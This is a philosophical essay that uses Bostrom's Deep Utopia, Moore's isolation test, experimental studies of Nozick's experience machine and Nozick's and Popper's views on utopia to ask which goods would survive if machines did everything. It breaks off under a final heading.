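In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which people might become redundant, as Hammerton (2024) explains in his review of the book. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid work. Bostrom thinks this is a fairly superficial problem, which people could solve by developing a culture that teaches them to enjoy activities such as sport, conversation, nature and the arts. Many retired people already manage this. *Deep redundancy* is worse, because it also affects what people do outside work. People would not need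 to exercise, since tiny robots could get their bodies into condition while they slept, or to study, since machines could put new knowledge and skills straight into their brains.

Bostrom considers ways people might spend their time, such as shopping, exercising and learning. According to *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis's review in Arena Magazine, he finds that many activities we call intrinsically valuable are in large part instrumental, and lose their appeal when nobody needs us to do them.

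A man who likes browsing in antique shops would say that he does it for its own sake, and he often comes home with nothing. But he is looking for something, perhaps the right lamp for the hall. If a machine already knew which lamp he would like best and had put it there, he could still go out and look at old furniture, and he might enjoy it, but his search would be over. He has never noticed how much of his pleasure depends on the search, because there has always been something to find.

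None of this requires us to believe that such machines are coming. Bostrom compares his project to a particle accelerator, which creates extreme conditions so that we can study the basic elements of our values. Hammerton thinks this is a good reason to ask the question, but complains that Bostrom never returns to the idea or explains how his particular discussions contribute to it.

### Raising a child when a machine could do it better

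Bostrom doubts that even parenting, which seems worth doing in any world, would always be worth doing. In *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson quotes him as writing that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent, and that you might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

Much of what parents do is a means to an end. They feed their children, change their nappies and teach them to read, and they are usually glad of help from someone who is better at a task. Few fathers feel they have lost something because a dentist looks after their daughter's teeth. If parenting were only a collection of such tasks, parents should welcome a machine that did them all better.

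The relationship seems to be left. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bi (2025) suggested to Bostrom that most people wouldn't hand over their role as a parent completely. Bostrom agreed that relationships are one of the more plausible places to find a purpose that survives. If a robot took over from a parent, he said, the value of continuing that relationship would be lost, even if the robot looked exactly the same and nobody noticed the switch.

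This argument works better for the mother of an eight-year-old than for the mother of a newborn, who has hardly begun a relationship she could continue. If a machine cares for the child from the first day, the relationship worth continuing eight years later may be the child's relationship with the machine. A defender of parents could say that the machine doesn't really love the child, so the child would be living with a kind of deception. That seems a good answer if the machine feels nothing. If it does love the child, the defender would need another reason to prefer the parents, such as the value of being brought up by one's own family.

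Whether DIY parenting harms the child also depends on whether being raised by a parent is itself good for her. Suppose a machine would give a girl a childhood worth 50, and her father's care, leaving aside who provides it, is worth 49. If being raised by her father is worth another 10 to her, he does her no harm by raising her himself. But if the 10 is good only for him, he is making her slightly worse off for his own sake. Most parents would be uncomfortable with that, though they already do it in small ways, such as keeping a child home from a better school because they would miss her.

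Calum Chace, discussing deep redundancy, adds that parenting would take up too little of a very long life to give it its purpose. A person who lived for ten thousand years and spent twenty of them raising a child would have spent 0.2% of her life on it. But this only shows that parenting can't be the whole answer. It could still be important, just as a wedding is important despite taking up an even smaller share of an ordinary life.

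### Five things that might survive

Bostrom proposes what he calls five rings of defence against futility, which are roughly pleasure, the texture of experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purposes, and social and cultural ties. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander presents Bostrom's ideas as answers to people with stricter and stricter standards for what counts as cheating.

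**Pleasure** would still be available, since the machines could make everyone feel wonderful all the time. It also needn't fade with repetition. Bostrom suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, might be as good as one you had a century before. This would be enough for a hedonist, but everyone else will also want to know what people are taking pleasure in, even if they agree that the pleasure is good.

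Bostrom uses **texture of experience** to mean things like appreciating beauty and understanding deep truths, perhaps with minds much better than ours. Moore ranked something close to this among the greatest goods, and it doesn't depend on anyone being useful. Discovery is less secure than appreciation, because machines may already have discovered everything. Bostrom suggested to Bi that people might save some mysteries for later. That would work up to a point. People enjoy crosswords even though the setter knows the answers, but finding an answer someone already knows is a lesser achievement than discovering something new.

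**Activity for its own sake** includes walks, hobbies and games. If nobody needed to run to stay fit, only people who love running would carry on. Alexander isn't sure that sport would last. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could predict exactly how much you would be able to lift in two years, and weightlifting would become a contest in following instructions. If people had artificial bodies, the richest person might simply buy the best one. These are reasons to think that competitions would be dull. But if Hurka is right that difficulty is what counts, they don't show that lifting the weight would be worth less, because a correct prediction doesn't make it easier to lift.

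An **artificial purpose** is a task that people take on, or that a machine designs for them, in order to have something to do. Climbing Everest is already an example, since a helicopter could take you up. Artificial purposes work well for people who want a challenge, but not for people who want to make a difference. Alexander describes a scheme to help the second group, in which one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber really does prevent some sadness. Alexander finds this gimmicky, understandably, since the first person made the promise only to create something to prevent, and could just withdraw it.

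He is more impressed by Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where utopia doesn't operate, so that a climber who falls really dies. But a fallen climber might change her mind and shout for help from the crevasse. If rescuers are allowed to come, the danger was never quite real, but if they aren't, the rules require people to stand by while she dies, just to make her climb more meaningful. It would be hard to call a place with such rules part of an ideal world.

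**Social and cultural ties** create tasks that only a particular person can do. A machine could make a better birthday card than your son, but not one that he drew for you. Alexander's other examples are a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, and religious duties such as fasting, which a robot can't do for you. He worries that religion would lose its mystery if people became intelligent enough to work out which one was true. The grandmother's wish doesn't have this problem, because she wanted *you* to remember her, and you can do so whatever else people find out. Of the five, social and cultural ties seem the best answer for someone who wants to be of use, because nobody invented the grandmother's wish to give you a job.

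Some people would have all five and still ask what the point was. Hammerton explains that, on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Deep redundancy would seem to rule this out. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things around us, which people in utopia could do better than we can, and he develops his own theory on which a life can be meaningful in that way. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory against its rivals or say how to weigh a loss of meaning against gains in beauty or pleasure. Both objections seem fair. Without a way to weigh these things, we can only hope that utopia's gains would make up for the lost meaning.

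In "Bostrom's Deep Utopia," a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson describes Nick Bostrom's book as being about how creatures very much like Bostrom would want to live. People who could redesign their minds might stop wanting to be useful, and then nobody would be unhappy about being useless. That would solve the problem only if the problem was their unhappiness. If being useful was good in itself, they would still have lost something good, even though they no longer wanted it.

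### Only a means, or good only when needed?

An activity may be good in itself only on condition that somebody needs it. If it loses its worth when nobody needs it any more, it wasn't necessarily just a means. Such an activity would have final value but not intrinsic value in Moore's strict sense, because its value would depend on something outside it.

We can see how these differ in the example of the childhood that is worth 50 with the machine and 49 with the father. Suppose again that bringing the child up may have a further value of 10. For now, it doesn't matter whom this value is good for.

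| | Parenting is only a means | Parenting is good in itself, needed or not | Parenting is good in itself only when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine exists, and the father brings up the child | 49 | 59 | 59 |
| A machine exists, but the father brings up the child | 49 | 59 | 49 |
| A machine exists and brings up the child | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the first column, the machine is a small improvement. In the second, the father should ignore it. In the third, he should let it take over once it exists, because 50 is better than 49. But things were even better before anyone built it, so its invention was a loss that refusing to use it can't undo.

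The law-change question can therefore mislead us. When we use it, we imagine that the child could thrive without her father's care, and then ask what we would lose by removing that care. In the third column we would lose nothing, so his care looks like a mere means. We miss the real loss because it happened earlier, when he stopped being needed, and we can find it only by comparing the world after the change with the world before.

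The first and third columns also lead to the same choice once the machine exists, so we can't tell them apart by watching what people choose. Whether people regret the change is more revealing. Someone who drives to the shop only to get chocolate won't be sorry if the shop starts delivering. Many parents would be sorry to learn that their children could do just as well without them, even if they were happy for the children. Their regret is some evidence for the third column, or the second, but it isn't conclusive, because a miser would also be sorry if money went out of use.

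Hurka's remarks about farming and medicine suggest the third column. He says utopians would lack the distinctive good of producing good things that would not otherwise exist. But requiring that the good thing would not otherwise exist seems too strict. Suppose a firefighter carries a child out of a burning house, and a colleague right behind her would have done it just as well. The rescue is no less worth doing, even though the child would have lived without her. Now suppose a perfect sprinkler system would have put the fire out before it reached the child. If the firefighter knows this and runs in anyway, her rescue starts to look as if it were done for show.

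Perhaps what matters is that somebody needs to act, even if it needn't be you. Most of us could be replaced at work by next month, but that doesn't make our work seem pointless. In a post-instrumental world, nobody would need to act, because every need would be met automatically.

Even if rescuing and curing people are good only when someone needs them, that doesn't mean we should keep fires and diseases going, any more than we should cause pain so that people can pity it. A utopia that abolished illness would lose the good of curing people, but abolishing it would still be right if illness is worse than curing it is good.

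But needing someone doesn't always involve an evil. A girl who wants her father to come to her school play isn't suffering from anything. She wants him there because he is her father, so a more capable machine couldn't take his place.

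## Does imagining a thing alone show whether it is good in itself?

In *The Ideal*, Moore tests whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether we would still judge its existence to be good. To compare two things, we imagine each by itself and judge which is better. The test removes a thing's connections to everything else. For example, a father who comes to his daughter's school play matters to her because he is her father, and the test sets that relationship aside.

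Imagining a thing alone means imagining a universe that contains it and nothing else. Hurka explains in *Moore in the Middle* (2003) that this is meant to stop the thing's relations to other things from affecting our judgement of it. Someone who pictures a hammer in a workshop will probably value it for the shelves it could be used to build.

Moore wanted the test to prevent two errors. The first is to think that whatever we can't do without is good in itself. Imagining a universe that contains only sewers, with no city to drain, exposes this error, because such a universe would plainly be worthless. The second, subtler error is to assume that if one part of a good whole is worthless alone, all the value must lie in the other parts. Moore blamed this error for the view that everything good is good solely because it realises someone's "true self". Suppose a woman realises hers by learning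 the cello. Moore asks whether realising a true self would have any value if it could exist by itself, without the music or the learning. If not, it can't be the only thing that makes her playing good.

### Three imaginary universes

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who had taught Moore, thought nobody would find it rational to aim at beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. Moore replied in *Hedonism* by describing two worlds that nobody will ever see. One is as beautiful as you can imagine, with mountains, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth containing everything that disgusts us most. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist, and thought we would have some reason to produce it rather than the other.

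Even if he was right, this comparison doesn't show that unseen beauty is good. The beautiful world would still be better if it were neither good nor bad and the filthy one were bad. To show that unseen beauty is good, we would have to compare the beautiful world with no world at all. It is also hard to imagine the beautiful world unseen, because picturing its mountains is much like looking at them.

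One way round this is to ask what we would give up for such a world. Suppose you could create it, but nobody would ever see it, and creating it would give a stranger a mild headache for one minute. Many people would refuse, which suggests that they think the unseen world is worth very little. Moore came close to this view in *The Ideal*, where he says that beauty nobody sees has negligible value compared with the consciousness of beauty. By 1912 he was inclined to think that nothing without consciousness is good in itself.

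Moore used the test on pleasure too. Plato had described someone who feels the greatest pleasure but has no memory, knowledge or thought, and so doesn't know that he is pleased. Plato called this the life of a shellfish. A hedonist can reply that she meant pleasure we are conscious of. Moore then asked whether it would be very good if consciousness of pleasure existed in enormous quantities and nothing else did, and he was sure it would not. He also imagined a world without beauty or affection, where people got the greatest possible pleasure from what he considered the lowest kinds of sex. Sidgwick would have to call this world heaven if it were pleasant enough.

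The second case includes people and what they are doing, so it doesn't really use the isolation test, and a reader's disgust may be affecting the answer. The first case uses the test properly, but a hedonist can doubt that anyone has managed to imagine it. People who try to picture pleasure without anything to be pleased about may picture a sort of warm fog. That sounds dull, and dullness isn't pleasant, so they may have imagined very little pleasure instead of a lot.

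Moore's third case is the eternal dreamer, who wrongly believes that her beautiful scenery and admirable friends are real. False beliefs usually cause harm, as when someone falls through ice they thought was thick enough to walk on. The dreamer is alone in her universe and never wakes, so her mistakes never have bad effects. If her life is still worse than the same life with real friends, the harm that false beliefs usually cause can't be the reason.

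But the universe with real friends also contains more people, and their lives are presumably good. To remove that difference, imagine two friends, Ruth and Clara. In one universe they spend eternity together. In the other, each is alone and dreams of the other, and every moment feels to both exactly as it does in the first universe. Both universes contain two people and the same amount of enjoyment. Many people will still prefer the first, seemingly because Ruth and Clara are really together there.

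In this example, the result also depends on what we isolate. Ruth's experience, considered by itself, is exactly the same in both universes, so on Moore's strict view it must have the same value in both. We can find a difference in value only if what we isolate also includes Clara.

### What fails alone may still be needed

Moore's analysis of enjoying beauty shows why we can't throw away everything that fails the test. Someone listening to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony hears the notes, notices how they fit together, and feels an emotion that suits them. In *The Ideal*, Moore thought the emotion would be worth little or nothing in someone who was aware of no notes, and that it could even be part of something bad if a person felt it towards something ugly. Hearing the notes without noticing any melody or harmony isn't worth much either. A planner who tested these parts one at a time and threw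 out each one that failed would end up without the enjoyment of music.

A list of things that seem good when imagined alone doesn't describe an ideal future. The list might include both solitude and company, but nobody can have both at once. We would also need to know how much of each thing to have and whether some would spoil others. So we have to test the whole as well, and for a complete future, that just means asking whether the future is good.

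Some things can't exist alone even in imagination. Equality is a relation between people, so any universe with equality also has people. The closest we can get to imagining equality alone is to compare two universes that differ in little else. In one, Ann and Bob each have a life worth 5. In the other, Ann's life is worth 8 and Bob's is worth 2. The totals are the same, and neither person knows that the other exists, so neither can envy the other. Someone who prefers the first universe seems to value equality. But this comparison can't show whether equality is good in itself or only improves a whole made up of people's lives.

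Freedom has the same problem, because somebody has to be free, and her freedom to swim requires water. So Moore can't have learned that freedom is worthless by picturing a universe containing only freedom. He may have pictured a free person who does nothing worthwhile and seen no value in her life. But that tests freedom together with a wasted life, and freedom might be worth more in a better one. Moore seems to have known that some things can't be isolated, because he asks what realising the true self would be worth "supposing that it could exist alone".

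The isolation test is more useful when combined with the law-change question, which asks what we would lose by removing one thing if everything else could stay. If removing something would be a loss, it may be good in itself or part of something good, and the isolation test can help us decide which. A listener who stopped noticing the melody would lose a great deal, but noticing it is worth little alone, so it looks like part of something good. It might instead be good for its own sake, but only in the right surroundings.

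### A frying pan, a pen and a hat

The main objection to the isolation test is that a thing can be worth having for its own sake because of its relations to other things. The test removes those relations, so such a thing would fail it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore was the first to raise the issue clearly. Earlier philosophers had written as if a belief could be better for being true, or a pleasure worse for belonging to a bad person. Ross later sided with Moore, while A. C. Ewing thought a theory that let relations count would be better.

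Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers had confused two distinctions. One is between things that are good as ends and things that are good as means. The other is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from elsewhere. If these distinctions are separate, a thing can be good as an end and still get its value from elsewhere. People who confuse them may conclude, for instance, that anything whose goodness depends on being pleasant is only a means to pleasure.

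One of Korsgaard's examples is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. A cook may love hers and refuse to exchange it for a plain one that fries eggs just as well, so she doesn't value it only as a means. But she might not value it in the same way if it couldn't fry anything. Its usefulness is a *condition* of its value but not the whole of it. In a universe containing only the pan, there would be nothing to fry, so the isolation test would class the pan with the sewers, as only necessary.

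Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree with Korsgaard that some final values depend on relations, but they think her general argument for this is mistaken. She argued that things can get their value from our interest in them. They reply that what makes something valuable may differ from the features we value it for. In chess, following a clear diagonal makes a bishop's move legal only because people adopted certain rules, but those rules aren't part of the move. Similarly, sunsets might be valuable only because people like them, but people like them for their colours. So Korsgaard needs cases where people value a thing for its relation to something else. The frying pan seems to be one, because its usefulness is part of what the cook values.

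Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues that a thing's value for its own sake may even depend partly on its having been a means. His best-known example is the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen helped to bring about a great good, and that seems to be why it is worth keeping now, even if nobody will ever write with it again. Another pen from the same box would write equally well but would not have this value. (Kagan calls the value "intrinsic", in the broader sense of the word.)

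Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add Napoleon's hat to their example of Diana's dress. The hat's value comes from Napoleon's importance, and it may be worth less if many of his other hats have survived. In a universe that contained only the hat, Napoleon would never have owned it.

A sceptic can say we are just being sentimental about hats. Michael Zimmerman asks why a postage stamp's rarity should make it valuable for its own sake when its helping people to communicate doesn't, since both are relations to other things. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen admit the worry is fair and don't try to answer it. They point out that the same question arises for anyone who thinks only a thing's own nature counts, since some features of that nature give it value and others don't.

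### Can Moore put the value somewhere else?

A follower of Moore can reply that the value belongs not to the pen itself but to a larger whole, the state of affairs in which the pen that signed the Proclamation still exists. Lincoln's signing is part of that whole, so the value depends only on the whole's own nature. We can imagine a universe containing only that whole and ask whether it would be good.

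Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets things the wrong way round. If it is good that an untouched wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that the value of a thing always makes its existence good. We may think Diana's dress deserves to be preserved without thinking the world is better for having it. It is also hard to say which state of affairs is supposed to have the value. It might be good that the dress exists, or that it goes on existing now that it is here, or it might only be bad if somebody destroyed it on purpose.

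A serious argument for the reply is that to be valuable is to be worth preferring, and that we prefer states of affairs. Someone who says she prefers an apple to an orange usually means that she prefers *eating* an apple. But valuable things deserve other responses too. We cherish a dress and protect a wilderness, and these responses are directed at the things themselves. Elizabeth Anderson gives the example of loving a man who is gravely ill. The best expression of that love may be to hope that he dies quickly, so valuing him can't just be wanting him to go on existing.

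This seems right about dresses and people, but someone comparing possible futures can usually ignore the dispute, because she has to rank states of affairs either way. She has a reason to object to a developer's plan to cut down an ancient forest and plant an exact copy, whether she thinks the forest is valuable because of its history or thinks it is good that a forest with that history exists. The difference matters more when she asks what to do about forests in general. If it is good that untouched forests exist, it seems natural to want more of them, whereas cherishing this forest gives her a reason to protect it but not necessarily to want another.

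Moore's reply preserves the test but makes it less informative. To judge the hat, we have to imagine a whole that includes Napoleon, his battles and perhaps all his other hats, and for the frying pan we have to include a cook and some eggs. There is no rule for when to stop, and the more we include, the less we learn about the thing we started with. If we include everything that might matter, we are judging the whole world again.

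### Does a thing keep its value in company?

The isolation test is meant to help us judge the value of things in the world, where hardly anything exists alone. It works only if a thing has the same value alone as it has alongside other things, which Moore believed. On the reading of organic unity that Korsgaard defends, a part can change in value when it enters a whole, so we can't infer its value there from its value alone.

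Suppose a sunset is worth a lot, but only if someone sees it. In the isolation test, we imagine the sunset with no one there to see it, which is exactly when it would lack that value. Korsgaard's reading is also closer to how people usually talk. They say that the sunset was wonderful, not that a combination including the sunset was.

*Two Kinds of Organic Unity* argues that each reading suits some views about value better than the other. One of its cases is achievement after death. Suppose a botanist spends her life breeding a disease-resistant wheat, and it succeeds ten years after she dies. On Korsgaard's reading, her work itself could become more valuable, in which case it is easy to say that her life was better for it. On Moore's reading, the extra value belongs to a whole that includes the work and the later harvests. That makes the world better, but it is less clear that it makes her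 life better, because part of the whole came after she died.

Moore's reading is better suited to vices of disproportion, in which someone cares too much about a small good compared with a great one. If a man is overjoyed when his team wins but only mildly pleased when a famine ends, the fault seems to lie in how his two reactions compare. He isn't wrong to be pleased about either, and we don't need to say that his joy at the match becomes bad when he hears about the famine.

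The readings also differ on whether some situations contain any good at all. Suppose a bully enjoys making a child cry, and his pleasure would usually be worth 2 by itself. Moore can say that the pleasure is still worth 2, although the whole situation is terrible. Most people will think nothing in the situation is good. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, uses the connection between values and reasons to argue that even a thing's intrinsic value can change with its context. If we have no reason to be glad that the bully is enjoying himself, it is odd to say that his enjoyment is good.

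*Two kinds of holism about values* defends Moore against Dancy. It considers two assumptions, that a whole is worth the sum of its parts and that a part is worth the same wherever it is. Together they would rule out cases like the sunset, so Moore rejects the first and Dancy rejects the second. The paper argues that Dancy's choice multiplies values needlessly, since it gives the same thing different values in different places, and that it threatens the connection between values and reasons that he appeals to.

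Neither view seems right about every case. Moore's explains why we regret pain even when someone deserves it, and Dancy's better explains the case of the bully. Moore's test depends more on values staying constant than his conclusions about the best futures do. If values can change with context, we can still compare whole futures, but we can't work out what something contributes to a future by imagining it alone.

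### The experience machine

All of this assumes that people's judgements about imaginary cases are some evidence of what is good in itself. Philosophers have tested this most thoroughly with the *experience machine*, which Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined scientists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were really floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. He asked whether you should plug in for life. Everyone else can plug in too, so you needn't stay out to look after them. In a later version, you forget that you ever plugged in.

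Life in Nozick's tank is much like the life of Moore's dreamer, but Moore asked which universe would be better, while Nozick asked what you would choose for yourself. Nozick expected most people to refuse the tank, and philosophers took this refusal as a refutation of hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about living in reality, and the best explanation may be that reality is worth caring about. The argument is weaker if something else explains the refusal equally well.

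Most people do refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) chose reality, with no significant difference between marketing and philosophy classes. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the case rules out, such as fear that the machine might malfunction.

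Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the choice. In a version that The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, a man in sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave students different descriptions of what was waiting for them outside:

| What De Brigard told the students about their real life | Share who chose to stay in the machine |
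|---|---|
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| It is not at all like the life they know | 59% |
| They are millionaires in Monaco | 50% |

The prison result comes from only 24 students. It is also weak evidence about how much people value reality, because almost anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% who chose reality in this version as a sign of *status quo bias*, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are, but a dislike of prison would explain that figure just as well.

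In the Monaco case, half of the students chose to stay. People who value reality should want to leave, and so should people who value pleasure if they expect to enjoy being rich. Some of the students may have been attached to the life they had, whether or not it was real.

That attachment need not be a bias, since leaving the machine means losing everyone you know, and someone might reasonably want to stay with them. Weijers reports that Basil Smith (2011) tested this objection and found that the loss of relationships may have made status quo bias look considerably stronger than it was. Smith also gave a more varied group from two countries a case like the one in the middle of the table, and 71% chose to stay. The figure may have been higher because Smith's version put more emphasis on having to start life again.

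### A decision for Boris

Weijers tried to keep people's attachment to their own lives from affecting their answers by asking about a stranger named Boris. Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose where to spend the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. The students were told to ignore the effects on his family and society and say which choice would be best for Boris himself. This time 54.5% of them chose the machine.

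That is much higher than the 16% who chose it in Nozick's version. But only about 80 students answered the question about Boris, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, and we can't tell whether most people would choose the machine for him.

Weijers earlier argued, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explains why people refuse to plug in. His later experiments suggest that it is only part of the explanation. He tested intermediate versions between Nozick's scenario and the one about Boris, which differed by roughly 40 percentage points in support for the machine. About 16 of those points came from removing distracting details and 12 from asking about a stranger. Only the remaining 12 came from saying that Boris had already spent half his life in the machine. In a test the year before, that same change had raised support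 from 48% to 60%.

The students who chose the machine for Boris may still have thought that reality mattered. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that life in the machine was far more pleasant. Suppose a student values contact with reality at 20, and Boris's pleasure at 100 in the machine and 60 outside. She will choose the machine, because 100 is more than 60 plus 20. She gives the same answer to Weijers's question as a hedonist would, though she isn't one.

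Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and put the question to 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online service. Seventy-three of them (90%) chose reality for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Rowland's study has a serious flaw because people couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist should give. The omission is regrettable, but it probably didn't produce the result. People who saw no difference would presumably have chosen each life about equally often. Rowland also asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

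In *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) raise a better objection to comparisons like this one. When two lives differ only in that one has an extra good, people may choose that life too readily. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that reality mattered would have a reason to choose the real life, because Boris wouldn't have to give up any happiness. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also suspect that people prefer the real life because a real scientist or novelist does some good for others, even when asked only what is good for her.

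Together, the two studies suggest that most people give reality at least a little weight, since they choose it when they give up nothing by doing so, but that about half think a much more enjoyable life would outweigh it. Rowland's result is evidence against the view that people care only about how a life feels, but it doesn't support Moore's further claim that the dreamer's life is *greatly* inferior to the real one.

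Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with pills. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29% chose the pleasant option when it was a machine and 53% when it was a pill. More people may have accepted the pill because it changes how they feel while they go on living in the real world, although it may also help that a pill is less frightening than a tank.

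Guido Löhr (2018) found little sign that philosophers are better at this. When he gave them several versions of the case, their answers were only slightly more consistent than other people's. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers had misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39% of the others. Some said they couldn't leave their husband and son, although the question was only about what would be best for themselves.

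### Preferring the life one has

Suppose a couple turn down a better flat across town. They may be giving too much weight to losing their current flat simply because it is already theirs, or they may love it because their children grew up there. From the outside, both look like a preference for staying put. The first reason is a mistake, but the second is much like loving a grandmother's ring, which nobody thinks is a mistake.

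People's refusal to plug in doesn't by itself show that they value reality. They may be afraid of the machine or attached to their friends. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that they may dislike taking risks. These explanations weaken Nozick's argument, but they don't support hedonism. The students who turned down Monaco were hardly thinking only of pleasure, and something can be valuable even if people also have bad reasons for wanting it.

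De Brigard also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people already find meaning and fulfilment. This is weaker evidence than his title suggests, because a friendship formed in Second Life can be with a real person, while Moore's dreamer has no friends. The buildings in Second Life are only pictures, but other users control the characters.

Attachment to one's own life matters to the person who has it, but it is a poor guide to what an ideal future should contain, because the people born there will be attached to other lives. A reader who wouldn't leave her village for someone's utopia may be right to stay, but her great-grandchildren might grow up in the utopia and be just as unwilling to leave it for the village. Neither her reluctance nor theirs would show which place is better. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the reversal test to check for this kind of bias.

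Moore's question has an advantage over Nozick's here because we aren't asking anyone to leave their current life. When we compare the universe where Ruth and Clara are together with the one where each only dreams of the other, neither life is ours. We may fail to imagine the dreams properly, or feel sorry for the dreamers because we know something they don't. But if we still think it is better for the two friends to be together, we can't explain that as reluctance to give up the life we have.

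## Can an ideal future be proposed without listing its goods?

The villager who won't move to the utopia and the great-grandchildren who won't leave it could all live where they prefer if both places existed and people could move between them. Robert Nozick makes a proposal of this kind at the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book in which he introduced the experience machine. He describes an arrangement in which people could find out for themselves what they would do all day in an ideal society, without saying what that would be.

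This seems to avoid both errors Moore complained about, because an author who lists no goods can't leave out a great one or include a mere means.

### A utopia made of utopias

Nozick starts with a thought experiment in which you imagine any world you like, choose who else lives there, and move in. Everyone in it has the same power, so anybody who would prefer a different world can imagine that one and go there. Your world lasts only if nobody in it can think of a lasting world they would rather live in. Nozick doesn't let you describe people in a way that you know guarantees they will want to stay, so you can't, for example, imagine people who want nothing more than to be your slaves.

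We can't create worlds or people at will. The nearest real arrangement, which Nozick calls the *framework*, is a wide range of communities. People can join a community if its members admit them, reshape it as they wish, and leave. Monks, libertines, capitalists and communists could each have their own. A community could ban certain books or make its members share everything equally, but it couldn't force its way of life on outsiders.

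His main reason is that people differ so much. He gives a long list of names that includes Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them.

Even if one kind of society were best for everybody, Nozick doubts that anyone could discover it by thinking alone. He imagines cavemen trying to work out the best society for all time, and asks why we should do any better. He prefers a *filter device*, which starts with many candidates and removes the bad ones. People try out communities, leave or change the ones they dislike, and copy the ones that work. This takes less knowledge than designing a society from scratch, because people can recognize a bad community without knowing how to design a good one.

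The filter works only if people leave bad communities for better ones. Suppose a woman's village is worth 40 to her and another community would be worth 60, but by moving she would lose friends and familiar places worth 30 to her. She stays, so the worse community keeps her as a member. Nozick admits that "if you don't like it here, leave" is a poor answer to someone who has put down roots, and suggests that people joining a community could insist on a contract that compensates them if the community changes. He also admits that some communities may try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

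Better contracts and better information would help with those cases, but not with a community whose members all live in experience machines. Nobody there wants to leave, so it passes the filter. Nozick can't conclude that it is one of the best communities, because he argued against plugging into the machine. He could say that its members were entitled to choose it, but that wouldn't show that they chose well.

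Some good communities might also fail the filter. Nozick mentions a utopian who believes that a certain way of life is best even for corrupt people, who would never choose it. If the utopian is right, people trying out communities may never discover that this way of life is best.

Nozick says the framework is the best way to find out which community is best, if any is. He also says the purpose of designing utopias is to get communities that people will want to live in and will freely choose. Moore would call this second statement a claim about what is worth having, and a doubtful one, because people can want to live in a place that lacks great goods.

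### Fighting evils instead

Karl Popper, in *Utopia and Violence* (1948), wanted politicians to stop aiming at ideal societies altogether. He attacked the idea that political action is rational only if we first decide what the ideal state would be. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Science can't tell us which ultimate ends to choose, and argument can't always settle the matter either.
2. So people with different ideals will often disagree in the way that people with different religions do.
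3. An ideal society takes a long time to build, and the builders will go round in circles if they keep changing their aim.
4. So they will be driven to suppress their rivals and critics, by violence if necessary.

Popper recommends that we fight the most urgent evils directly, for example by building hospitals and guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, and leave happiness to private effort. He thinks we can agree about evils more easily than about ideals, because the people who suffer from evils can tell us what they are like. Karnofsky's survey gives this view some support, since respondents liked the absence of hunger and violence much more than any complete utopia.

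The argument about violence is good against people who would force an ideal on everyone. Nozick calls them *imperialistic* utopians. He distinguishes them from *missionary* utopians, who hope to persuade everyone but won't use force, and *existential* utopians, who only want their kind of community to exist for those who like it. A missionary who fails to persuade her neighbours needn't crush them, and she can change her mind halfway. Popper himself says he has no objection to political ideals as such.

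His advice also relies on judgements about what is good. He counts illiteracy among the evils to fight, but it is a misfortune for us because of what reading makes possible, and would not be one where there was nothing to read. Similarly, if a town has to build its new hospital on the site of either the concert hall or the football pitch, then even if everyone agrees that disease is an evil, that won't tell them which site to use.

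People also don't complain much about goods they have never known. If a society had lost all its music three hundred years ago, nobody would report this as a misery, and a government that only listened for miseries wouldn't notice. Popper could reply that people who are left alone will rediscover music, and perhaps they will. But he would then be defending freedom by its results, and we couldn't check that defense without some idea of which results are good.

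### Goods nobody has imagined

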